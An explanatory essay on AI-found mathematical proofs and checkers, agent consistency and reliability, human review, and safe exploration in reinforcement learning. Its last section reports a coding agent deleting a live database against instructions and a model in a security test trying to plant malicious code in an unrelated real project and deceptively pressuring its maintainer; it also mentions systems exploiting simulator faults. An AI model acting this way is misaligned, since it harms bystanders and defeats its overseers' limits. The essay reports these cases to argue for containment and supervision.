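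Sometimes both the answer and the argument are surprising. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how fast the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. OpenAI's models proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues were often extremely confident that it was 2. He was sceptical, but never expected that proving it was more than 2 would be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

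A checker allows people to accept a result before they understand it. Yuen discusses an AI proof in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. The result had been one of his favourite open problems since he proved a weaker version in 2016. He presumed the proof was correct, partly because he had heard there was a Lean version. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results at once. Aaronson notes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that only some had Lean certificates and that people had understood almost none of the proofs. Without a certificate, mathematicians have to rely on slower checking by experts.

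Experts can also work on understanding a proof after a computer has checked it. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured a limit on how much faster quantum computers can be at certain tasks. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls that an attempted proof in 2019 contained an error. An AI system found a correct proof in 2026. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, then reorganised the AI's proof into four main steps and explained how each relates to earlier work.

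### Consistency in pipelines and brainstorming tools

Rabanser and colleagues point out that consistency matters more in some uses than in others. If an agent writes code in an automated pipeline, its users expect the same request to produce the same result. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be poorly suited to its purpose. Developers can use the temperature setting to make outputs more or less varied.

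The novelist needs only one useful idea from a brainstorming tool and can ignore the rest, while the pipeline's owner needs every step to succeed. If each idea has a 5% chance of being useful, twenty independent ideas have a 64% chance of including at least one useful one, but the same idea repeated twenty times still has only a 5% chance. If each of a pipeline's twenty steps has an independent 5% chance of an error that ruins the result, the whole pipeline has only a 36% chance of working.

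Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection about creative tools by letting users omit or reweight any measure that does not suit their purpose. This is reasonable as long as users drop only the measures that concern content. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, but it should never send them to a competitor.

They also argue that more autonomous agents need to be more reliable. A bad suggestion from an assistant is merely annoying if a programmer reviews it, but every failure takes effect when nobody reviews the output. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works without review.

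A reviewer's value depends on how many failures they catch. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks fails about 100 times in 1,000. If a reviewer catches 90% of those failures, about ten get through, and an agent without a reviewer would have to succeed on 99% of tasks to match that. If the reviewer catches only half, about 50 get through. Zhou and colleagues cite warnings that human review can give a "false sense of security".

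### Exploration in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program takes an action, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. It usually has to try other actions to find out whether they are better, and researchers call this exploration.

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes. The main road always takes 10 minutes and the park normally takes 8, but on its only trip through the park, the robot got stuck behind a crowd and took 12. If the robot always chooses the route with the better average so far, it will never enter the park again, and its next 1,000 trips will take 10,000 minutes. If on every tenth trip it instead takes the route with the worse average, two more trips through the park bring the park's average down to 9.3 minutes. The park then becomes its usual route, and the 1,000 trips take 8,232 minutes.

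Systems stop improving when they stop exploring. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments in which digital evolution could adjust its own mutation rate. Researchers expected this to improve results, but the rate evolved to zero. Because most mutations are harmful, this helped in the short run, but it prevented any later improvement. At the other extreme, AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with completely random play and became arguably the strongest Go player in history, according to Hassabis.

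A Go program can safely try any move the rules allow, but a delivery robot that tries new actions might drive in front of a lorry. Methods of *safe exploration* let a system try new actions while limiting the harm they can do. One method puts a separate program between the learner and its motors to block any action that would break a rule, such as a rule against leaving the pavement. The robot can then try any route that follows the rule. For this to work, engineers must know the rule in advance and the robot's sensors must recognise the edge of the pavement.

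Another method starts from behaviour that is known to be safe and expands it gradually. Suppose the robot must be able to stop within one metre, and it stops within 50 centimetres at 4 km/h. Engineers assume that each extra kilometre per hour adds at most 40 centimetres, so the robot may try 5.25 km/h. At that speed it stops in 86 centimetres, so it may try about 5.6 km/h next.

The method is safe only if its assumption is correct. If the engineers had assumed 25 centimetres instead of 40, the robot could have gone straight to 6 km/h. But braking distance rises with the square of speed, so it would have needed about 1.13 metres to stop.

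Engineers can also limit the average harm during learning, but a low average does not rule out a rare, severe accident. They can instead let the system make its mistakes in a simulator, but Feldt's experiment shows that it may learn to exploit the simulator's faults. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check the simulated behaviour regularly, as well as the scores, and to search for loopholes as an adversary would. They call for careful supervision in safety-critical uses.

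### Two agents that crossed the line

Writing software can be exploratory work. If a coding agent solves a problem in an unexpected way, a programmer can test the code and discard it if it fails. But Rabanser and colleagues report that in 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. This happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

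This surprising action broke a limit and took effect without a check. The user had said what they wanted, but the agent could still delete the data. If it had worked on a copy, or had read-only access to the live database, the same mistake would have done no damage. With a recent backup, the user could have restored most of the data, but not anything added since the backup.

The other case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model reached a real software project unrelated to the test, tried to get malicious code into it, and used deception to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute says that no harm resulted.

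Evaluators run such tests partly to discover attacks they have not thought of. The same behaviour would have been a useful finding on a closed network with a copy of the project, but on the internet it affected someone who had never agreed to take part. Software projects usually have their own check, a maintainer who decides which code to accept, but here the model put pressure on that person.

The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not reduce how often it attacked. When the researchers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often answered that it would be harmful. Predictions based on those answers would have been badly wrong. A closed network would have protected the maintainer without anyone having to predict the model's behaviour.
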